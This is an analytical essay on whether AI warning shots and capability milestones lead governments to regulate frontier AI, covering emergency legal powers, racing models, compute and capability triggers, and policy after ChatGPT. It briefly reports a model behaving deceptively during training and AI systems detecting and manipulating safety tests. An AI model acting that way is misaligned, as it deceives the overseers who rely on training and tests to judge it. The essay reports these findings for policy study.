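In *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry*, Holly Elmore (2025) doubts that correctly attributing a disaster to AI would be enough to make governments act. She founded PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development, and she is tired of hearing allies say that they can only hope for a warning shot. She asks readers to imagine that an AI system running intensive care equipment kills several thousand patients. One hospital blames a power cut and another a software update. By the time investigators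 find the real cause, most people have lost interest, and some of the remaining debate is about end-of-life care.

On her account, a warning shot works on someone only under three conditions:

- The person already knows that such an event would confirm that AI is dangerous and requires urgent action.
- The person can recognize the event quickly for what it is.
- The event suggests what to do next.

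The release of ChatGPT met these conditions for Elmore, who quit her job and started campaigning within months. But she had already spent years thinking about whether a machine could learn to talk. She contrasts this with an Anthropic experiment in which a model behaved deceptively during training. AI safety researchers had long agreed that such a result would justify stopping, she writes, but when it came they argued about whether it counted.

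The opposite view has some psychological appeal. *Warning Shots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how its author ignored an unhealthy habit until a blood test showed alarming numbers, and changed almost immediately only because the risk now felt real. But the story fits Elmore's view fairly well, because the author already knew that the habit was unhealthy and what to do about it.

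Some readers of her post replied that ChatGPT did set off a burst of policymaking, even if little of it lasted. Others argued that people who expect sudden opportunities should prepare differently from people who expect progress to take long, steady effort, for example by keeping proposals in reserve. She accepted the advice but insisted that none of it works without that effort.

Leicht and Elmore seriously weaken the idea that a disaster will make the public demand the right law. They do less to show that governments won't notice AGI, because an intelligence agency can act on a classified test result even if no one has been harmed and the press hasn't reported it. But officials who learn of a danger this way will probably treat it as a security problem and respond through the executive branch, possibly without making a public rule.

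### Governments have the legal power

In the United States, the main legal tool is probably the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) explains that some of its powers are much better established than others. The government can demand information, and the Biden administration used this power to make AI companies report on their training runs and safety tests. It can also require a company to serve the Pentagon before other customers.

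It is less clear whether the government can force a company to accept a new kind of contract. The act gives the president very broad power to allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary, but presidents have barely used that power since the Korean War.

In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic, whose contract prohibited the Pentagon from using its model Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Rozenshtein thought the act's breadth arguably favored the government if it only wanted the same model without those restrictions. Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks like a new product, and the act doesn't clearly let the government order one. Courts are also skeptical when officials claim vast powers under vague laws. But Hegseth didn't need to win in court if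 the threat was enough to change the company's behavior.

Export controls turned out to be a faster tool. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those it employs, from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Just Security, the order most likely relied on a 2018 law that lets the department privately tell a company that it needs an export license. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of export law unprecedented. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) described the legal authority as "plausible", while an essay for the Harvard Law Review questioned whether access to a model counts as an export. The department withdrew the order on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos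 5*.

These episodes are strong evidence that governments can act without a new law, but they don't show that the powers will last. The Congressional Research Service notes in *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* that most powers under the Defense Production Act were set to expire on September 30, 2026, and that a bill to extend them for five years would also limit when the president may use the broadest ones. An order to one company is also a poor substitute for a general rule, because it sets no standard for other companies.

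A government that takes legal control of a company may not gain control of what makes it valuable. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, points to tacit knowledge, the know-how that researchers carry in their heads. The Cairo Review raises a similar problem for China, whose government has far more power over private companies. A seized lab that lost its best engineers could fall behind even with privileged access to state computing power. This is a good objection when a government wants to run a lab, but it matters little when the government only wants to stop a release.

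### Governments will use the power

The most plausible account of how governments would use their power has them taking it in stages. The Cairo Review expects Washington to start by demanding visibility, through tests and incident reports. It would then attach conditions to training and release, and later integrate the companies into defense work, with classified projects and priority access to chips. Formal seizure would come only if these steps failed or a crisis intervened. The article lists four things that could push the government along:

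- a model that crosses a widely recognized threshold, for example in hacking or biology
- a major advance that officials learn about too late
- military dependence on frontier models
- a geopolitical shock, such as a Chinese breakthrough

The first of these is the capability milestone people usually have in mind, but the others give a government more reason to secure AI for itself than to slow it down. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic fits this pattern. Hegseth wanted fewer restrictions on a model. Lawfare reports that when he dropped the threat to use the Defense Production Act, he moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk.

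Aschenbrenner doesn't predict regulation. He thinks safety standards might suit a world in which AI develops slowly, but he expects managing superintelligence to be "more like fighting a war". His essay is therefore weak evidence that AGI will lead to licensing or audits, although people often cite it as evidence that the government will act.

A government that does want to restrain AI may restrain the wrong thing. Leicht recalls that France noticed the German threat in the 1930s and responded by strengthening the Maginot Line, which German forces went around in 1940. Developers work hardest to prevent the worst harms, so the first AI scandal to reach the front page could involve a smaller, stranger harm that they missed, such as a deepfake that moves the stock market. A wave of layoffs would bring unions and employers into the policy discussion instead of specialists in frontier AI. Once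 politicians have taken sides and passed a law, a later and more relevant shock may have less effect.

Leicht probably exaggerates when he suggests there is only one chance. The thalidomide scare led Congress to pass an important rule, even though the rule didn't match the scare. An agency set up to deal with deepfakes could later take on other duties.

A disaster can increase enthusiasm for AI. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* treats hostility to further AI development as a separate test of an event, and finds that many likely disasters would not easily pass it. A pandemic would make governments want AI that designs vaccines. A cyberattack would make them want AI that defends networks, and Anthropic gives network defense as its reason for continuing to release models that hackers can misuse. Footage of armed robots might horrify people, but if robots are destroyed in place of soldiers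 being killed, voters may want their own army to buy them.

### A model of racing

One might still expect a big enough danger to make everyone cautious. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses game theory to argue that it won't. Two rival states are developing AGI, and each must decide whether to deploy it first (and become the "leader") or let the other do so (and become the "follower"). Their payoffs are:

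- **Leader:** (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- **Follower:** SπV − (1 − π)D

V is the value of AGI and π is the probability that it is safe. D is the loss to each player if it isn't safe, I is what the leader spends on deployment, and S is the follower's share of the value. Tan assumes S is close to zero, because the winner would dominate the loser in every field.

Both payoffs include the same expected harm from disaster, (1 − π)D, because an uncontrolled AGI would hurt the follower as much as the leader. Subtracting the follower's payoff from the leader's cancels this term and leaves (1 − 2S)πV − I. Deploying first is therefore better than following whenever V is greater than I / [(1 − 2S)π], however large D is.

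Some made-up numbers show how this works. Suppose that V is 20, I is 10, π is 0.8 and S is zero.

| Cost of disaster (D) | Deploy first | Let the rival deploy | Neither deploys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | −14 | −20 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −194 | −200 | 0 |

Deploying first beats following by 6 in both rows, although the disaster in the second row is ten times worse. In both rows, the expected losses from deploying exceed the expected gains. With these numbers, a player would deploy first once V passed 12.5, but the expected gains would cover the expected losses only once V passed 37.5, or 262.5 if D were 1,000. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", and it widens as the disaster gets worse.

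Tan's comparison leaves out the last column of the table, which shows how much depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy if you don't. A player who was confident that the rival would hold back would hold back too, because 0 is better than −14, so the danger in that case is a lack of trust. Tan acknowledges that a 2025 RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon found that mutual restraint can be stable when the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. He replies that they model the choice before a race starts, whereas his players are already racing. The United States and China may already be racing, but building that into the model assumes much of what it is supposed to prove.

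The result also depends on both players having the same chance of deploying safely. If each believes its own AGI would be safer than its rival's, the harm from a disaster matters to the comparison again, and each hurries because going first seems to protect the world. Tan suggests that AI companies already reason this way. A player who thought its rival was more careful would instead have a reason to wait.

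The result also depends on the quite speculative assumption that the winner takes everything. If the follower received half the value of AGI, neither player would gain by going first. In the example with D at 100, a 40% share for the follower would be enough to delay deployment until it was worthwhile for both players together.

Tan concludes that warning shots will not stop the race, because they only raise people's estimate of D, which cancels out. This is too strong, because a disaster could also convince both players that AGI is less likely to be safe, which would lower π, and π doesn't cancel out. If π fell from 0.8 to 0.4 in the example, the threshold for deploying first would double from 12.5 to 25, which would slow the race somewhat but not stop it.

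The model has different implications for companies and for countries. One of Tan's remedies is to make developers deposit a large sum, which they forfeit if they deploy AGI without an independent safety certificate. A government can impose this on companies within its borders, so racing among American labs is a reason for regulation, but nobody has the authority to impose it on both the United States and China.

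### Subsidies, shares and takeovers

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) notes that a congressional commission on China has already formally called for a "Manhattan Project for AGI". The commission was alarmed about AI in much the way the argument predicts, but it recommended racing to build AGI.

Public ownership is another possible response, and it drew interest from both left and right in June 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. A public fund would hold the shares, have voting rights and board seats, and pay dividends to ordinary Americans. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, reports that President Trump said days later that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had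 privately suggested something similar to officials. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objected that nationalization would speed up the merging of corporate and government power.

None of this was mainly about safety. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) attributes Trump's interest to profit, and Sanders wanted to share the wealth. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) recommends that the government take over the companies if they fail commercially and turn them into national labs under democratic control. A government with shares in AI companies would gain from their growth, which could make it more reluctant to regulate them. Sanders's fund might be an exception, since its board members could in principle vote to delay a dangerous model.

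A full takeover could restrain AI development. A single national project would have no domestic competitors, so it could use some of its lead to work on safety, which Aschenbrenner thinks private labs would struggle to do without coordinating. It would also limit how many groups had access to the most dangerous models. But it would replace competition among companies with competition among states, and it would give extraordinary power to whoever ran the government.

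Even the milder steps can make a race more likely. The Cairo Review reports that Chinese analysts see the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and the presence of the company's engineers at the National Security Agency, as proof that Washington won't let private safety commitments constrain it. American analysts often assume that Chinese labs are already effectively state-controlled. If each government interprets the other's oversight as mobilization, both will be less likely to believe the other would hold back, and Tan's assumption about the rival will become more realistic.

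## How laws decide when a model is advanced enough to regulate

A general rule for frontier models has to define them, and it needs a legal trigger, the condition that brings a model or developer under the rule. A government doesn't need a definition to order a single company to restrict a model, as the Commerce Department did to Anthropic in June 2026. Existing laws rely mostly on the computing power used in training and the developer's revenue as triggers. Lawmakers can also use safety tests, an official's decision or an incident. All of these stand in for how much harm a model could do, which nobody can measure directly.

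### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer's chips perform while training a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, starts at 10^26, which is ten times higher. Developers do the measuring, either from the hours their chips ran or from a standard estimate:

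C = 6ND

C is the compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the parameter takes about four more operations.

Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives:

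6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

The model therefore used nearly four times the European threshold but well below California's. At the same size, it would have needed about 41 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations. Meta also reported 30.84 million hours of chip time. At roughly 400 trillion operations per second per chip, that comes to 4.4 × 10^25 operations, about 17% more than the formula gives. Both estimates put this model between the two thresholds, but a difference of that size could matter to a developer whose model is close to one.

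Compute is useful as a threshold mainly because a developer can estimate it before training starts, without anyone having to agree on what intelligence is. A compute threshold also exempts most small companies, because training above it is expensive. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it accepted the threshold of 10^26 operations as a starting point but warned that some powerful models might fall below it.

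One reason is that many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold. DeepSeek reported that the model beat Llama 3.1 on most tests, with less than a tenth of the compute.

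Reinforcement learning further weakens the link between compute and ability. In this kind of training, a model attempts many problems and the developer's software rewards the attempts that succeed. A modest amount of it can improve a model's reasoning far more than the same amount of ordinary training would. Both the European and Californian rules count the computing operations used in reinforcement learning, but outsiders rarely know how many attempts a model made, so they can't easily check the total with C = 6ND.

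Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger model's answers, is harder to deal with. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained several small models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with its reasoning model R1. One with 7 billion parameters solved 55.5% of the problems in a difficult American high school mathematics competition, while OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o solved 9.3%. The small model's ability depended on computation that had already been used to train R1. The RAISE Act, which New York legislators passed in June 2025, covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost exceeded $5 million, but distilling a 7-billion-parameter model can cost far less.

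Training compute also leaves out the compute and software used when the model runs. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, or 8.1 × 10^11 for Llama 3.1. A model that writes a million tokens of reasoning before it answers uses a thousand times as much compute as one that writes a thousand, and it will often do better on hard questions. The software around a model can also greatly affect its performance. GPT-6 Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 came from the same trained model, so a training compute threshold would apply equally to both.

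A fixed compute threshold also goes out of date. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match the performance of a model trained today with 10^26 operations using only 10^25 in a little over two years. Under SB 53, a state agency reviews the law's definitions every year, and the European Commission can change the EU's threshold. Compute is probably still the best first filter available, as long as it isn't treated as a measure of danger.

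### Revenue

California adds a revenue test. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the full duties of SB 53 apply to developers that pass the compute threshold and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Developers that pass only the compute threshold have lighter duties.

Revenue is easy to verify because accountants and tax authorities already measure it. It is a sensible guide to which companies can afford to comply, but it doesn't measure anything about the model. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, raised about $3 billion in its first year without selling a product. A company like that could train a frontier model and still avoid the full duties.

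There is also some disagreement about whom the revenue test protects. Cesar Fernandez, who handles state policy at Anthropic, told WIRED that it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold". WIRED counters that a few promising startups might, because a competitive frontier model now takes billions of dollars in capital. That seems right, though a startup with half a billion dollars in revenue can presumably afford the legal costs of complying.

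### Tests of dangerous capability

Testing what a model can do addresses the actual concern more directly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks, shows how one might define a capability threshold. One of its thresholds is a system that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons. A higher one is a system that could give a well-funded team the expertise to develop a new weapon without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

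Developers run most of these tests themselves, sometimes alongside a government body such as CAISI. This is a serious weakness if a high score brings new duties. So far companies have mostly wanted high scores, and Sarma and colleagues report that Meta submitted a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 model to a public leaderboard. A company could also tune a model to look harmless. Anthropic acknowledges that AI systems may themselves become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

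Tests also become outdated quickly. MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, appeared in 2020, when GPT-3 scored about 43% and human experts about 90%. Three years later GPT-4 scored 86.4%, and the test could soon no longer distinguish between the best models. Some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions in advance. When researchers hid one of the answer options, GPT-4 correctly guessed the missing option 57% of the time. Sarma and colleagues recommend that organizations independent of the labs run the tests, using secret test sets and new questions every month.

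A legislature can't update a statute every month, so a law that named a particular test would soon be useless. Even Anthropic can't specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed the company's thresholds. A workable law would probably describe the dangerous ability and let an agency choose the tests. The agency would still have trouble with negative results, because a model that fails a test today may pass it next month with better prompting or tools.

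### Official designation

Some laws let officials decide that a model is covered. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It can consider the model's test results, size and reach. The act presumes high reach once a model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The developer of a model above the 10^25 threshold can argue that it is an exception.

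Designation works well for distilled models and others that a formula misses, but only if an agency knows the model exists and is willing to act. Officials can also abuse this discretion. The Pentagon moved to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a contract dispute, not after finding that its model was dangerous. Published criteria help, like the scores regulators use to decide which banks need closer supervision, but an agency would need a reasonably good measure of danger to score models the same way.

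### Incidents

A rule can also take effect when something goes wrong, whatever the model's size, but incidents are hard to define. The definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) includes events that "could plausibly lead to" serious harm, ranging from deaths to violations of intellectual property rights. Alejandro Ortega of the safety lab Apollo Research thinks this is too vague to use in an emergency. For example, if a developer's staff learn that someone will use their model to amplify an attack on a water treatment plant, they may not know whether the event qualifies unless they have an expert on water systems on call.

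Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that developers do most of this work in advance:

1. Before releasing a frontier model, the developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument with evidence that the model doesn't pose an unacceptable threat.
2. Any event that weakens a claim in the case counts as an incident. If the developer has claimed that its model can't help a non-expert attack critical infrastructure, and someone uses it for coaching on how to attack an electrical substation, the claim is evidently false.
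3. The developer tells a government agency within 24 hours of discovering the incident, and the agency coordinates an emergency response if necessary.
4. The agency investigates the cause, with access to the model and the company's documents. It can then require every relevant developer to fix the weakness.

The proposal borrows from industries that already report near misses. American nuclear plants must notify their regulator within 1 to 24 hours, depending on severity. In 2024 a Connecticut plant reported that a backup containment structure had not worked for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown. These precedents suggest that companies can be made to report quickly, but that regulators may still be slow to respond. The 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant led to new fire safety rules only in 1980.

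Ortega admits that developers would have reason to claim as little as possible, since fewer claims mean fewer incidents to report. He suggests that the agency review each case before release and insist on broad claims, for example that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. He does not settle how much evidence it takes to "weaken" a claim, or how hard companies must look for incidents.

A bigger limitation is that the regime covers only publicly released models. It would not have covered an accident with a model like the one OpenAI credits with the Navier–Stokes proof, which the company was using internally. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write cases for internal use too, and this seems essential if companies use their most capable models internally for months before releasing them.

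### Why no law uses AGI

No law in force makes a developer's duties depend on AGI, which has no agreed test. The other triggers have faults, but regulators can apply them using a number, a test result or a report.

Uneven abilities make this worse. Sarma and colleagues point out that a system that outperforms people in 80% of domains could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the remaining 20%. A company and a regulator could study the same model and disagree in good faith about whether it is AGI, and a court would have to decide between them while the company continued to sell it. A law triggered by AGI could also take effect too late to address dangers in hacking or biology.

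The closest anyone has come to a binding AGI trigger was a private contract. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license only "pre-AGI" technologies to Microsoft. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause over the next seven years. The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter was much too loose for a contract worth billions. According to documents reported by the news site The Information in 2024, the companies had agreed to define AGI as the point when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

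That definition at least used a number, but it had little to do with intelligence. It might include a very popular chatbot but would exclude a highly intelligent system that nobody paid for.

The contract also had to settle who would decide whether AGI had been reached. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI alone could originally declare AGI, and that Microsoft worried a premature declaration could cost it its rights. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration. According to OpenAI (2025), verification would end revenue sharing with Microsoft and could end Microsoft's access to confidential research methods before 2030. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, even after AGI. It could also pursue AGI itself, but if it used OpenAI's technology before a declaration, its models would be subject to compute thresholds,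 which can be checked.

The panel arrangement lasted six months. On April 27, Microsoft (2026) announced terms under which OpenAI's payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft has a non-exclusive license to models and products through 2032. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison and The Decoder both conclude that the clause is gone. Greg Brockman's remark in September that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger supports their conclusion. OpenAI's proclamation of "the AGI era" that month therefore didn't change what it owed Microsoft.

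Two companies with good lawyers and a lot of money at stake tried to determine when AGI had been reached using a verbal definition, a profit target and a panel of experts, then replaced all three with dates. A legislature would face the same difficulties and would also have to apply its definition to companies that had never agreed to it.

### Different triggers for different policies

Sarma and colleagues suggest replacing the single threshold with rules that tie security requirements to demonstrated capabilities, and labor policy to observed economic effects. For security, this means testing models before release, which requires access to the models and people who know how to test them. Support for research should continue whatever anyone believes about AGI.

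Governments can wait to pay out extra unemployment benefits, but building the systems to deliver them takes years. If AI quickly replaced a large share of office workers, a government that started preparing only when the layoffs appeared in its statistics would not have those systems ready in time.

Sarma and colleagues also advise against "trip wires" that would set off a policy automatically. They note that AI has passed professional exams and one difficult benchmark after another, and that no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They wrote this in early 2026. The later export order against Anthropic is arguably a counterexample, although it lasted only 18 days. They propose instead agreeing in advance on developments that would make officials reconsider their plans, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research. This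 is more realistic than an automatic rule, but officials could easily reconsider and then do nothing.

### When a company meets its own threshold

AI companies have set capability thresholds of their own, and one of them concerns the automation of AI research. Anthropic treats this threshold as met under either of two conditions:

- Its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
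- The company observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, and it is plausible that automated research is a substantial cause.

Doubling the rate of progress here means fitting two years of progress into one. If more chips and better algorithms normally produce a ninefold gain in a year, doubling the rate would produce an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one. The normal rate is what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. The new rate must be double that, and also double the fastest progress Anthropic has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

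On November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated that it had met this threshold. The statement appeared in an amended prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the versions. The original of October 26 warned that Anthropic might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. The November 2 version added that this had happened before, and said that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. Anthropic based its November 10 determination on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

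Only the day before, Anthropic had published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this conclusion uncertain. The two statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns where the company's research is going. It also makes sense to count expectations, because a benchmark can confirm faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. But outsiders can hardly check Anthropic's claim. The prospectus doesn't identify the future models or give the expected speed-up, and the evaluation group METR, which had access to internal data, couldn't publish Anthropic's forecasts because of redactions.

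Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. Under its policy, the company plans to:

- pursue ambitious security research
- log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats, including from its own staff and models
- test its models systematically for dangerous tendencies
- publish its findings, subject to outside review

Semafor reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped the policy's earlier pledge to stop training past a certain threshold unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. One executive said that unilateral promises made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, if Anthropic goes ahead partly because its own models add little to the existing risk, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must still approve.

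No law attaches a consequence to the announcement either. SB 53 comes closest, because it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Anthropic supported the law partly for this reason, and *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (Wu, 2025) quotes the company's view that transparency commitments now "can't be abandoned quietly". But Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply, which it describes as covering cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control. The research threshold is in the company's voluntary policy, and SB 53 has no equivalent.

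Securities law probably gives the statement the most force. A company selling shares has to disclose important risks, and investors can sue if a prospectus misleads them. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. An investor could have a claim if the statement were false, but no regulator has to do anything if it is true.

Anthropic once hoped that thresholds would have more influence. In explaining its current policy, it said it had expected to use evidence that AI had crossed an important threshold, such as being able to support the production of biological weapons from start to finish, to persuade governments and other companies to require safeguards. The draft bill to let CAISI limit the pace of capability growth would give the US government a way to respond to the research threshold, but Congress has not passed it.

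## What governments did after ChatGPT, 2022 to 2025

The release of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, was the first AI milestone that almost everyone noticed, which makes it a useful early test of the claim that milestones force governments to act. It was a modest advance in capability. OpenAI had finished training the underlying series of models early that year, and developers could already pay to use similar ones, but now anyone could try one for free.

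*Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats ChatGPT's launch as a focusing event and describes it as carefully staged. But OpenAI presented the chatbot as a "research preview", and its popularity surprised the company. The launch otherwise fits the idea of a focusing event fairly well. It was sudden, and most officials learned what the chatbot could do at the same time as everyone else. It had hurt nobody, but it made many people worry about what later systems might do.

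Italy was the fastest to take binding action. At the end of March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company made ChatGPT unavailable there for about four weeks while it added privacy notices and an age check. The authority could move quickly because it was enforcing a European privacy law that had applied since 2018, and its order had little to do with how capable the model was.

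### Attention in Washington

In early April 2023, an aide in the Oval Office asked ChatGPT to turn a Supreme Court ruling about the Delaware River into a Bruce Springsteen song. President Biden was impressed, according to Diamond's CNN report from that June, *From ChatGPT to executive orders*. By then senior officials were meeting two or three times a week on AI policy, which had moved "from the margins to a central priority". Several people also credited this shift to Jeff Zients, who knew the technology industry well and had become White House chief of staff in February.

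Attention to AI also rose outside the White House. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed about 500 local elected officials in spring 2022 and a similar number a year later for *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025). The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74% overall and from 43% to 68% among Republicans, which halved the gap between the parties. The researchers can't rule out causes other than ChatGPT, and local officials don't write federal law, but members of Congress seem to have reacted similarly. They introduced 181 bills related to AI in 2023, up from 88 the year before. State legislators introduced 191 that year and enacted 14, many on narrow subjects such as deepfakes in political advertising.

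### Voluntary commitments, then an executive order

The White House began by seeking voluntary commitments from AI companies. In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to test their models before release, share information about risks and invest in cybersecurity, as EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) reported. The testing would cover biological and cyber risks, and independent experts would do part of it. This probably required little extra work, because many of the companies already did such testing, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023). Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security called the commitments a valuable first step that "must lead towards future binding regulations" in the center's *Biden-Harris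 Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

The next step was partly binding. On October 30, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which the Federal Register (2023) published under the title *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. It told the Commerce Department to use the Defense Production Act to make developers of the most powerful models report:

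- their training plans, and how they protected training runs from sophisticated attackers
- who held the model's weights (its trained parameters) and how they secured them
- the results of tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping people make biological weapons

Until the department chose its own criteria, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners also had to report computing clusters that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second. A cluster with exactly that capacity, running at its theoretical maximum, would take almost 12 days to perform 10^26 operations. The government could therefore learn about the hardware before anyone used it to train a covered model. But the reporting duties gave the government no power to stop a model's training or release.

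The department sent companies a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, 88 days after the order. Under the Defense Production Act, deliberately ignoring such a survey can lead to a fine or prison. In September the department proposed a rule for a permanent system (Federal Register, 2024), which would have required companies to report quarterly and answer follow-up questions within 30 days. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds. It also said the threshold for models was higher than "all or virtually all models in use", so the rule was mostly preparation for future models.

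### Bletchley and the first safety institutes

Two days after Biden signed the order, Britain hosted the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to a declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) gives developers of the most powerful models a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety. It contains no deadlines or penalties, and it endorses a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation. Still, getting China and the United States to accept the same description of the danger was an achievement. The participants also commissioned a scientific report on AI risks, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

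Britain launched its AI Safety Institute on the summit's second day. It grew out of a taskforce announced earlier in 2023 with £100 million in funding, according to a ministerial statement on Parallel Parliament (2023). In the UK Government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, called ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise" from sudden advances by testing new models and doing its own research. It was not a regulator, would not certify any model as safe and had no authority over releases.

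The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute the same week, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that mostly writes technical standards. The institute had no authority over releases either.

### The Senate's forums

Only Congress could have turned these steps into lasting federal law. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, set out a framework for legislation in June 2023. Between September and December, he and three colleagues from both parties held nine closed "AI Insight Forums". Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman attended the first. Schumer said afterwards that everyone in the room had raised a hand when he asked whether the government needed a role in regulating AI.

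That agreement was too general to produce a bill. In May 2024 the four senators published a "roadmap" that recommended at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on AI research outside defense but left most questions about regulation to the Senate's committees. Congress passed no general law on frontier AI. The California legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill for large models, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024.

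### How much of this ChatGPT caused

A lot of AI policy was already under way when ChatGPT came out. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, although lawmakers added its rules for general-purpose models largely in response to ChatGPT. China issued rules on AI-generated images, audio and text five days before ChatGPT's release, and *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) calls the Chinese government an often overlooked first mover. The White House had published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022. NIST released a framework for managing AI risks in January 2023, but Congress had ordered it two years earlier.

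Biden also had other reasons for concern. Boak and O'Brien (2023) report in *Biden signing new AI order* that he had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and heard software that could clone a voice from three seconds of audio. He thought the government had acted too late on social media. He had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine. OpenAI had released the much stronger GPT-4 in March 2023, and in May hundreds of AI researchers and executives had signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Nobody can fully separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of these warnings, which ChatGPT had made people more willing to hear.

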